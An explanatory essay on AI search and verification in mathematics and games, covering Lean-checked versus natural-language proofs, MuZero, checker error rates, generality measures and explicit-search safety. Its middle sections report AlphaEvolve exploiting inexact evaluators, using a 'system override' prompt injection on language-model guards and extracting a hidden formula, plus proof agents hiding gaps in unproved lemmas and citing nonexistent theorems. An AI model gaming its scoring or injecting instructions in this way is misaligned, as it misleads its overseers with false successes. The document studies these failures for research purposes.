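Results from natural-language systems suggest that AI can do serious mathematics without a formal checker. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Deep Think and the OpenAI model that won gold at the 2025 IMO as natural-language systems from start to finish. People had to judge their proofs, whereas Lean had checked AlphaProof's a year earlier.

OpenAI has since produced a more important result this way. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. One of OpenAI's models disproved the conjecture. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the written proof was 18 pages long. Translating it into Lean later took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added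 to Lean's library. Lean has therefore confirmed the result, but it was not used to check the original written proof.

Tsoukalas and colleagues mention several more Erdős conjectures that a private OpenAI model resolved in 2026, and another that a group of volunteers settled with GPT-5.4. People have since used AI systems to translate many of the natural-language proofs and partial results into Lean. Experts still have to check the untranslated proofs themselves.

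These results show that a model can find difficult proofs without a formal checker to guide it, but not that it can do so without search. Epoch AI points out that AI companies have disclosed little about how they got their most impressive results, including how many problems they tried and how much computation they used. At least one of Google's natural-language provers, Aletheia, uses a great deal of computation to write and revise proofs repeatedly, which is a kind of search.

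Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős to measure progress more openly. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. It can use a computer algebra system and an offline library of mathematical papers.

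GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run. Repetition helped on a few problems. Astra disproved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and proved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. Most of the others remained unsolved after two to five attempts.

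The 3% score isn't comparable to the 2.5% of Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved, because Bloom picked unusually important problems and could choose only from those that people and AI systems had not yet solved. The benchmark may also underestimate what the models can discover, because the $300 budget has to cover the translation into Lean as well. A model that found an 18-page argument like the unit-distance disproof would score nothing if it couldn't also complete the formal version.

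### Which parts do better models replace?

Search is the first engineered part that better models are replacing. When Tsoukalas and colleagues planned their main run, simple loops had done poorly on competition problems, so they chose the full agent. By the time they compared the agents, language models had improved enough for the basic loop to solve most of the nine problems. They expect the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink as models get better.

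The basic agent still searches. Gemini proposes a lemma, abandons it when Lean finds a problem and records which approaches failed, so more of the search takes place in the model's output. Engineers provide the loop that starts new sessions and runs many copies until one succeeds. This loop is simple, but it matters because the basic agent would usually have failed on problem 125 with only ten copies.

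The generator has become more important in research mathematics, where only the strongest model solved anything. Geometry is an exception because the engine can test each guess in seconds and there are only a few kinds of construction to try. In Lean, random text would almost never form a valid step, let alone a useful one. The value of a learned generator therefore depends on the number of options and how quickly the checker can reject bad ones.

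The evidence about the checker is less direct, since all four agents used Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit its feedback with part of the basic agent's success, but they didn't test this. When they examined the full agent's failed attempts, they found that it often hid the main difficulty of a problem in a single unproved lemma, even when the prompt told it not to. It also cited supposedly known theorems that don't exist. Without a checker, an expert would have had to find these gaps by reading the proofs. The natural-language results suggest that strong models depend less on formal checking while they look for a proof, but someone still has to check that the proof is correct.

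A formal checker also can't verify that the statement matches the intended problem. For problems 125 and 741(i), the full agent first found proofs that used the wrong meaning of "density". Mathematicians corrected the statements, and the agent then solved the corrected versions.

The way a problem is stated can matter more than the search. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one of AlphaEvolve's problems, an inequality related to the uncertainty principle, to cover a wider class of functions. In the original version, AlphaEvolve and all the cheaper methods had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. In the new version, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This improvement came from people restating the problem, though models are starting to do some of this work. Gemini wrote the Lean statements for the 492 integer-sequence conjectures, and the agent had to prove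 that each definition gave the right first few terms before it could start on the conjecture.

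## What happens without an exact simulator or a reliable checker?

The rules of Go give AlphaZero the position that follows each move and the winner at the end. Most tasks lack an exact way to predict the next state, a reliable way to check the result, or both. A novelist knows exactly what the page will look like after the next keystroke, but no program can reliably tell whether the novel is any good. When a robot puts a cup on a shelf, a camera can confirm that the cup has arrived, but nobody can predict exactly how it will slide when the gripper touches it.

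A learned model can replace a missing simulator, and the system can correct the model whenever a prediction turns out wrong. A missing checker is harder to replace, because the system may have no way to detect the replacement's mistakes.

### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to compute the next position, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaces the rules in its search with three learned functions, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* calls representation, dynamics and prediction:

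- The representation function, h, converts recent board positions or screen images into a hidden state, s⁰, which is a large set of numbers.
- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the expected reward: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

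To look three moves ahead, MuZero runs h once and g three times, and f evaluates each hidden state they produce. The tree search is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, except that each node holds a hidden state instead of a board position.

DeepMind trains the three functions together on recorded games. Starting from a position in a game, the dynamics function is applied to each of the next five actions MuZero took. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that, at each step, the predicted policy matches the search's choices, the predicted reward matches the points the game gave, and the predicted value matches the result. In Atari games, which can be very long, the value target is the points from the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the points that will follow.

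MuZero's model is trained to predict only what the search uses, so its hidden state doesn't have to look like the board. Many earlier systems learned to predict every pixel of the next image, including details that don't affect the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale that sets human testers at 100%. In 42 of those games, it beat R2D2, the best earlier system, which had no model to plan with.

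In Go, MuZero's learned model was accurate enough to support much longer searches than those used in training. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but its play kept improving with up to 10 seconds and still matched that of AlphaZero, which had the exact rules. Extra search helped much less in Atari, where scores stopped rising at about 100 simulations per move and then fell slightly. DeepMind attributes this to a less accurate model.

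### The experience and rewards MuZero needs

MuZero operates without the rules only inside its search. During training, an ordinary game program still computes the result of each real move and provides the list of legal moves in the current position. Engineers also used some knowledge of chess when they gave the network the last 100 positions, instead of AlphaZero's eight, so that it could predict draws correctly.

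Collecting enough experience is harder outside games. The main version of MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of Atari games, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. DeepMind could finish training in 12 hours because a computer can run many copies of a game at once. A robotics team would need about 7,700 robots to collect as much experience in that time.

A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, uses its experience more efficiently by searching old recordings again with the latest network to produce better training targets. Its median score was 731% after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. A single robot could practise for that long, though it might break things while learning. MuZero also trains separately for each game.

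MuZero also depends on a reward from outside. An Atari game displays its score, so the network can learn to predict it. If nobody can measure success, the network has no reward to learn from. The published version predicts a single outcome for each action, so it doesn't represent chance. DeepMind did not apply it to games with hidden information, such as poker.

A model learned from experience is most reliable in situations that resemble that experience. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies unlike those it was trained on. The policy network partly makes up for this by steering the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. But this limits how much planning can add, since a much better plan is likely to include unfamiliar actions. In robotics the problem could be serious, because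 a search for the plan with the highest predicted reward will tend to favour plans whose reward the model overestimates, although the robot can detect the error by trying the plan.

### How a small error rate limits a long search

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is right, and a checker accepts every right proposal but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The checker accepts all 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of accepted answers are right.

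If p is the share of proposals that are right and e is the share of wrong proposals that the checker accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + e(1 − p))

The number of proposals does not appear in the formula. A million proposals would produce ten times as many right answers and ten times as many wrong ones, and somebody would have to find the 1,000 right answers among 10,990.

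| Change | Right proposals | Wrong proposals accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| Ten times as many proposals | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| A generator that is right ten times as often | 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |
| A checker with a tenth of the errors | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Both improvements | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| An exact checker | 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 100% |

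A second checker with the same 1% error rate would also raise the share to 91%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's. Two language models trained on similar text may well accept the same wrong answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examine this limit for computer programs in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. Programmers usually check code with tests that cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more of these false successes, so repeated sampling could not raise a weak model to the accuracy a sufficiently strong model reaches in one attempt.

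The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the search, but in an evolutionary loop it can rise. Once a wrong program gets a high score, the loop puts it into later prompts as a program to modify, so a rare mistake by the evaluator can spread through the whole pool.

### Evaluators that AlphaEvolve exploited

Georgiev and colleagues ran into this on the first problem they tried. They wanted a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, and their evaluator estimated the overlap with numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the integration was inaccurate and gave an impossibly high score.

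Mathematicians had already proved an upper limit of 0.411 for this problem, so a false record is easy to spot. Without that limit, the false record might have looked like a discovery. Georgiev and colleagues say they would allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width if they tried the problem again. A similar loophole can appear when a condition must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the evaluator tests it only at selected points.

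Language models made even weaker evaluators. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified a hidden mathematical function. The program could pay to see the function's value at a point, or to ask a simple question of a language model that knew the function. Testing one program took hundreds of calls, so the researchers used a very cheap model and instructed it never to reveal the function. AlphaEvolve found ways to phrase a question that made the model repeat the formula. The researchers then restricted the model to "yes" and "no", which stopped the leak, but many of its answers were wrong.

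A second experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards, one of whom always lies, and three doors hiding prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found two questions that guarantee the $110 prize if the guards follow their rules. But the models often misunderstood these convoluted questions, so the strategy earned only $83 on average.

Simpler wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried what its own notes called "prompt injection", which is text that gets a language model to ignore its instructions. The final version told the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, and it earned $110 every time. The evaluator therefore gave full marks to a solution that broke the puzzle's rules, after giving a correct solution a lower score.

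An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing when the system isn't exploiting a loophole. In one problem from the 2025 IMO, the goal is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a square grid so that each row and column has exactly one empty square. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for every size of grid, but tested it only on grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 36 or 2,025. It found the best tiling for all of these grids, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

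One defence is to use a fast check during the search and a strict one at the end. For the problem of spheres touching a central sphere, the evaluator measured how much the spheres overlapped. Because computers round numbers, the total rarely came out as exactly zero. The researchers accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰, because they could then prove that a nearby arrangement had no overlap. For a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest object that can get through a corridor with two turns, they estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84 but could guarantee only 1.81. Both figures are above their estimate of 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

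A strict final check rejects false results, but only after the search has wasted computation on a loophole. An exact check may also be too slow to run on every candidate. For the uncertainty principle problem, the researchers had to choose between a fast evaluator that rounded numbers and a slower one that used exact fractions.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean almost never makes an error in checking whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant.

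The two Erdős problems with the wrong meaning of "density" show how small the difference can be. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. For some sets this share never settles on one value, so mathematicians use the lower density, the lowest value the share keeps coming close to, or the upper density, the highest. The original problems said only "density", which Tsoukalas and colleagues corrected to lower density in problem 125 and upper density in problem 741(i).

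Something similar happened with a problem from mathematician Ben Green's well-known list, which asks whether two classes of functions are the same. The AlphaProof Nexus agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent could not immediately solve that version. A numerical calculation then suggested a counterexample, the researchers wrote it as a new Lean statement, and the agent proved that it worked.

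People noticed these errors because they knew the problems and read the statements. For the 492 conjectures about integer sequences, testing each sequence's opening terms can catch a wrong definition, but not a wrong claim about a correctly defined sequence. The researchers therefore reviewed the results by hand and counted only the 44 conjectures with correct statements and no earlier proof.

Mistakes like these are probably more common among solved problems than among unsolved ones, since a wrong statement can be much easier to prove than the intended one. The agent solved only 9 of the 353 Erdős problems. If 1% of the Lean statements had been both wrong and easy to prove, they would have added three or four false successes. Lean still saves people a great deal of work, because an expert has to check only the statement and its definitions instead of the whole proof.

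### Learned judges, recorded data and experiments

Language models can judge work that no program can score exactly, but not reliably. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the cheaper model that ranks unfinished proofs in AlphaProof Nexus gave high ratings to failed attempts that hid the main difficulty in an unproved lemma or relied on theorems that don't exist. In this system, such errors only waste effort, because the finished proof must still pass Lean's check.

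Georgiev and colleagues could partly check some of the proofs that Deep Think wrote in ordinary language. When AlphaEvolve found a new construction for the finite-field Kakeya problem, Deep Think derived a formula for its size. In three dimensions, the researchers could compare the formula with the actual sizes for several prime numbers, and a match made the proof more believable. In four dimensions, the formula was only approximate, so they could not compare exact numbers, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof to translate into Lean. Neither check could therefore be used on the harder proof, where an error was probably more likely.

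In the sciences, a system can use recorded data to evaluate candidate programs. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepEvolve, which adds searches of the scientific literature to an evolutionary loop. DeepEvolve improves programs for nine tasks in chemistry, biology, materials, mathematics and patents. Most of the tasks involve comparing predictions with known answers.

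| Task | Starting score | DeepEvolve's score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading chemical structures from images | 0.189 | 0.256 | 35.9% |
| Properties of polymers | 0.677 | 0.771 | 13.9% |
| Progression of Parkinson's disease | 0.532 | 0.588 | 10.5% |
| Finding cell nuclei in images | 0.319 | 0.341 | 6.9% |
| Properties of molecules | 0.792 | 0.815 | 3.0% |
| Matching phrases in patents | 0.804 | 0.815 | 1.4% |
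| Breakdown of mRNA vaccines | 0.719 | 0.721 | 0.4% |

An open imitation of AlphaEvolve without the literature search improved its score on predicting molecular properties only from 0.791 to 0.797 in 100 rounds, and its best program came from the first generation. An evolutionary loop can work outside mathematics if there is data to test it on, though many of the gains are small. Liu and colleagues also had a language model rate the ideas behind the programs, but the loop scored each program by running it. A good score shows only that a program fits recorded examples, so somebody would have to make a new polymer to find out whether it has the predicted properties.

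*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tests how much a search loop adds when programs are selected by benchmark score. A language model states a hypothesis, predicts the result, writes a program, tests it and explains any difference between the prediction and the result. The system wrote a program that finds the DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. On data for 132 proteins, this program scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and 0.5 for guessing.

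He then removed parts of the system. Seven of the ten versions of the loop did no better than drawing separate programs from the same model and keeping the best. The complete system did worse than this simple method and used seven to eight times as many tokens. On a separate set of genomic data, the best program from a loop and the best from simple sampling scored within 0.002 of each other. This is one researcher's preprint and mostly concerns one task, but it agrees with Gideoni and colleagues' findings on simple sampling in mathematics. If most of the improvement comes from generating many programs and selecting among them, the quality of the result is limited by the quality of the score used to select them.

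Laboratory experiments are a better check than another language model because their errors have a different source. Smith contrasts Sakana AI's The AI Scientist with FutureHouse's Robin. The AI Scientist uses a language model to decide whether a research paper is acceptable, and this reviewer shares the biases of the model that wrote the paper. Robin plans its work around laboratory tests. According to Smith, it produced the first drug candidate proposed by an AI agent and confirmed in cell cultures, though success in cells does not guarantee that a drug will help patients.

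Experiments are also slow. AlphaEvolve typically needs to sample and test thousands of programs. If each test were a day-long experiment, running 1,000 of them one after another would take nearly three years. A laboratory can run many tests in parallel, but each round of an evolutionary search depends on the results of earlier rounds.

The table arranges some common kinds of task roughly from the most reliable feedback to the least.

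| Domain | Predicting the effect of an action | Judging the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Exact rules | Exact rules | Few other tasks have such complete rules |
| Proofs in Lean | Lean runs each step | Exact, for the statement as written | The statement may not say what people meant |
| Mathematical constructions | The computer runs the program | Exact or approximate score | Search can exploit the approximations |
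| Atari games | Game program, or a learned model during search | Score in the game | Learning a model takes a vast amount of play |
| Ordinary software | The computer runs the program | Tests on some of the inputs | Wrong programs can pass |
| Predictions from scientific data | The computer runs the program | Comparison with recorded results | New cases may differ from the records |
| Robotics | Approximate simulators and learned models | Sensors, for simple physical goals | Practice is slow, and unfamiliar situations mislead the model |
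| Drug discovery | Partial models of chemistry and biology | Laboratory tests, then trials in patients | Each test is slow and expensive |
| Proofs in ordinary language | No program computes the result of each step | Experts or language models | Errors can look convincing, and experts have little time |
| Research ideas and essays | No reliable way to predict their effects | Opinions of people or language models | Judges disagree, and no exact standard can settle it |

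## Is one algorithm that learns many tasks a general agent?

AlphaZero has a general training method, but each trained network plays only one game. Whether AlphaZero counts as general depends on which of two definitions we use.

### Two definitions

Let S(π, T) be the score of an agent π on a task T, and let s(T) be the score that counts as doing well. A learning method L takes a task and returns a trained agent, L(T). Then, for a given set of tasks:

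- L has algorithmic generality if S(L(T), T) ≥ s(T) for every task T in the set.
- π has single-agent generality if S(π, T) ≥ s(T) for every task T in the set, without retraining between tasks.

L(T) can be a different agent for each task, but π must be the same agent for all of them. Single-agent generality is the stronger property, because if π does well on every task, a trivial method that always returns π also has algorithmic generality.

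An engineer could meet the definition of single-agent generality by putting 60 trained networks on one disk and adding a short program that recognises the game and loads the right network. The package would play 60 games but be useless at the 61st. Single-agent generality is therefore impressive only if the tasks include some that the agent was not trained for.

### Counting the trained agents

Silver and colleagues trained three AlphaZero networks. The networks don't even have the same inputs and outputs:

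| Game | Input | Moves the network can output |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 17 grids of 19×19 | 362 |
| Chess | 119 grids of 8×8 | 4,672 |
| Shogi | 362 grids of 9×9 | 11,259 |

The chess network would not play shogi badly. It could not play at all, because a shogi position doesn't fit its input.

For MuZero's results, DeepMind trained 60 agents, one for each of 57 Atari games and three board games. A single network could have accepted all the Atari games, since they all use screen images and at most 18 actions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* also reports that some settings differ between the two groups. For example, MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

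A method that works on many tasks has to cope with very different scores. A board game ends in −1, 0 or 1, while an Atari score can reach hundreds of thousands. MuZero's search therefore rescales each value Q using the lowest and highest values in the current tree:

(Q − min) / (max − min)

If the values in the tree run from 1,000 to 5,000, a move worth 3,000 is scaled to 0.5, so the engineers don't have to tell the program what a good score is in each game.

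Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, took this approach further with DreamerV3. One of its networks learns to predict what will happen after each action, a second judges the predicted outcomes, and a third learns to choose actions by practising on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. During play, the third network chooses each action without any search, so DreamerV3 produces end-to-end learned agents. To handle large and small numbers with the same settings, it compresses many of them with the function

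symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,000,000 into 13.8.

Hafner and colleagues report results on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. In the table, each of their eight benchmarks has one agent per task.

| Benchmark | Agents | GPU-days for each | GPU-days in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 7.7 | 439 |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | 16.1 | 258 |
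| DMLab, 3D mazes and similar tasks | 30 | 2.9 | 87 |
| BSuite, small diagnostic tasks | 23 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Minecraft | 1 | 8.9 | 9 |
| Robot control from body sensors | 18 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Atari with two hours of play | 26 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Robot control from images | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

That makes 191 agents and about 800 days on one graphics processor. Some games and control tasks appear twice, with different inputs or amounts of practice. Hafner and colleagues repeated most of the training five or ten times with different random starting points, so the study produced roughly 1,000 agents. The configuration also varied slightly, with a smaller network for the control agents and different amounts of training per step of experience across benchmarks. Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model for all these domains to future work.

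Even the claim that one algorithm can learn many tasks is only approximately true, because average scores can hide failures on individual tasks. In the Atari game Pitfall, DreamerV3 and MuZero both scored 0 after 200 million frames, while the human reference score is 6,464. In Montezuma's Revenge, DreamerV3 scored 1,852 and MuZero scored 0, compared with 4,753 for the human.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

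Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

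Legg and Hutter use IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example of an agent with very low universal intelligence, because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly everywhere else. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A trained AlphaZero network has much the same weakness.

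Under these weights, a specialist scores very low. Suppose chess took only 20 bits to describe, which is far too few. A perfect chess player that failed at everything else would score 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000001. An agent that collected a tenth of the reward in a 5-bit environment would score about 0.003, over 3,000 times as much. Learning shogi and Go as well would barely raise the chess player's score.

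This preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The measure is also hard to use, since no program can compute K exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

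Legg and Hutter's definition is still useful because it allows the agent to learn. It places no limits on an agent's internal workings, so we could treat the entire DreamerV3 program as the agent, including the part that adjusts the weights. This agent would start with random weights in every environment and get credit wherever it learned quickly enough to collect some of the reward. It would probably score much higher than any of the 191 trained networks. On this reading, algorithmic generality is a real form of general intelligence, and it belongs to the learning program rather than to the trained networks.

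AlphaZero fits this reading less well, because people have to program the rules and the board encoding before it can learn a new game. DreamerV3 needs less preparation, but someone still has to connect it to each environment and supply a reward.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or giving it enormous amounts of practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from that experience.

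DreamerV3's Minecraft result looks different by this standard. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game without human data or a designed sequence of lessons. Every agent found at least one diamond during its 100 million steps of training, but by the end they found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since that player already knows the game and has a lifetime of experience with objects and tools, but Chollet's definition takes such prior knowledge into account.

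Another test is whether learning one task reduces the training needed for the next. If a system needs N games to learn shogi from scratch and M games after it has learned chess, then M/N is the fraction of the training it still needs. For AlphaZero the ratio is 1 by design, because training for shogi starts from random weights and uses nothing learned from its 44 million games of chess. Marcus noted in 2018 that there was no evidence of transfer between AlphaZero's games, whereas people can carry over some of what they learn from one turn-based game to another.

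Chollet's argument also applies to single agents with many skills. A disk full of specialist networks can perform many tasks well, but it learns new ones no more efficiently than any single network on it.

### In defence of the general method

A general learning method may be a greater achievement than a general agent with a fixed set of skills. Hafner and colleagues point out that moving reinforcement learning to a new domain, such as from video games to robotics, normally takes a lot of expertise and adjustment. They ran DreamerV3 on Minecraft with its default settings because training was too slow for much tuning. Each agent trained for nine days on one graphics processor. An earlier agent, VPT, learned from recordings of human players and needed 720 processors for nine days.

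Once a method works without adjustment, training a new specialist takes mainly computing time. The 60 MuZero agents are therefore evidence of the method's strength, since nobody had to design a strategy for any of them. People are also born unable to play chess, shogi or Go, but with a brain that can learn all three, and it may be fairer to compare AlphaZero's algorithm with that brain than with a chess champion's. But a champion who takes up shogi still remembers how to play chess, while AlphaZero has no way to add a second game to a trained network.

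Some of AlphaZero's narrowness was also a design choice. Marcus suspected that AlphaZero would need retraining for a board of a different size, but KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu introduced in 2019, learned to play on boards from 9×9 to 19×19 with one network. This is possible because a convolutional network's pattern detectors work on a board of any size. KataGo shows that an AlphaZero-style network can learn a family of related tasks, but they are all versions of Go, so it is weak evidence about unrelated tasks.

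### From Gato to language-model agents

DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Zolna and colleagues presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was an early large-scale attempt to build a single general agent. One transformer with fixed weights played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It was trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of them.

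Gato learned mostly by imitation. For its control tasks, its developers recorded demonstrations, largely from specialist agents that had been trained separately, and trained one network to copy them. They therefore used algorithms that can learn many tasks to produce a single agent that could perform many tasks. Hafner and colleagues object that this approach works only where expert data is available. The approach also leaves open how well the network would do on a task that no specialist had learned.

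Later agents start from a general language model instead. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) uses a Gemini model to follow instructions in 3D video games, and its developers report that it can also act in games it was not trained on. This is better evidence that a single agent is general than a high score on familiar tasks, though the new games share many features with the training games, such as walking, collecting objects and using menus.

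By 2026, the strongest candidates for general agents were general language models with access to tools, which could do a far wider range of tasks than any AlphaZero network. The basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus, for example, solved nine Erdős problems using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not retrained for the task and which people also use for ordinary writing and programming.

Two things complicate the comparison with AlphaZero. Language models learn from so much text that it is often unclear whether a task is new to them, so their range of skills may partly reflect the range of examples they were trained on. They can also learn a task from instructions and examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. This meets the definition of single-agent generality, which excludes only retraining, but the agent may still be learning each task.

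### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind has used both approaches to search for faster ways to multiply matrices. AlphaTensor, which Chen and Jiang describe as an improved model based on AlphaZero, turns the search into a single-player game. For 2×2 matrices, the game starts with a 4×4×4 block of numbers, eight of which are 1 and the rest 0. These numbers record which entries of the first matrix must be multiplied by which entries of the second, and where each product goes in the answer.

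Each move chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the block. The game ends when every number is 0, and the number of moves equals the number of multiplications in the finished method. Strassen's method takes seven moves. AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in 0-and-1 arithmetic.

One AlphaTensor agent can handle matrices of several sizes, as KataGo handles several board sizes. But every move AlphaTensor can make is a step in a multiplication method, so it could not attempt to schedule jobs in a data centre.

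AlphaEvolve worked on matrix multiplication, data-centre scheduling and dozens of other problems, and nobody trained a new network for any of them. This was possible because it searches by changing programs, and a program can describe a solution to almost any well-defined problem. Under the two definitions, AlphaEvolve as a whole is a method L, since it returns a new specialised program for each problem. For example, the scheduling formula it found can't multiply matrices. However, Gemini acts as a single agent π inside the method, since the same weights propose changes for every problem.

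AlphaEvolve's evolutionary loop is general in a more limited sense. It can work on any program that can be scored, but it contains no knowledge of subjects such as spheres or data centres. Simple sampling did well in Gideoni and colleagues' low-budget tests, which suggests that most of AlphaEvolve's range across tasks comes from Gemini.

The user's contribution is harder to judge. In Legg and Hutter's framework, every environment comes with its own rewards, so an agent doesn't score lower because someone else set its goal. They compare this to animal tests, where researchers use food to guide an animal towards a task they can't explain to it. DreamerV3 had similar help in Minecraft, where it earned a point for each of 12 items that lead up to a diamond, starting with a log.

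An evaluator for AlphaEvolve often contains more than a goal. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, had to close loopholes in theirs. Choosing a problem only sets the goal, but designing a score that leads the search towards a good answer is part of solving the problem, and AlphaEvolve leaves much of that work to people.

An experiment could measure how much of AlphaEvolve's generality depends on the experts who set up its problems. Researchers would give the system a set of new problems in ordinary language and have Gemini write the evaluators and starting programs. They would then repeat the runs with evaluators and starting programs written by experts, and independent mathematicians would check all the results against the original problems. If the results were about as good without the experts, the generality would come mainly from the model and the evolutionary loop.

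## Are explicit search systems safer than end-to-end learned agents?

In AlphaEvolve, the user writes the objective as a program, so anyone can read how it scores a solution. The developers of an end-to-end learned agent know what they rewarded during training, but the trained network may favour something slightly different, and nobody can yet read its weights well enough to find out. This difference is the main reason for thinking that explicit search is safer, meaning less likely to do serious harm that its operators did not intend, and easier for them to correct.

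### What a written objective allows

People can examine a written objective before the system runs. The search also leaves a record. AlphaZero's tree, for example, contains every move the search examined, how often it tried each one and its estimated value. Engineers can cap the number of simulations or forbid particular moves. A separate program can check the result before anyone uses it, as Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs. If the objective turns out to be wrong, engineers can change it, in some systems without retraining the network.

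A rule can quickly fix a fault in a learned system, as an experiment with KataGo showed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result. This stopped the attack and left KataGo about as strong as before.

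The rule only filters the moves KataGo may play, so it doesn't need a tree search. Engineers can apply the same kind of filter to an end-to-end agent and check its outputs too. Any system with well-defined actions and a good checker has these two advantages.

The systems also differ in how easily their objective can be changed. AlphaEvolve's users can write a new evaluator, and AlphaProof's users can enter a new theorem. AlphaZero is less flexible because its value network has learned to predict the winner under the existing rules. Suppose engineers counted draws in chess as wins for Black. The search would apply the new rule to games that ended inside the search tree, but the network would still evaluate every other position under the old rule until the engineers retrained it.

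### LeCun's agents with guardrails

Yann LeCun wants to build general agents around stated objectives. As LeCun (2024) describes the design in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, a perception module first estimates the current state of the world. A learned world model then predicts the states that an imagined sequence of actions would lead to. The agent searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, using tree search or another method:

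total cost = task cost of the final state + sum of the guardrail costs of all predicted states

The task cost measures how far the agent would be from its goal. The guardrail costs are permanent terms that penalise dangerous states. For example, a robot might have two ways to carry a pan of hot water across a kitchen where a child is playing:

| Route | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
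| Straight across, close to the child | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Around the table | 6 | 0 | 6 |

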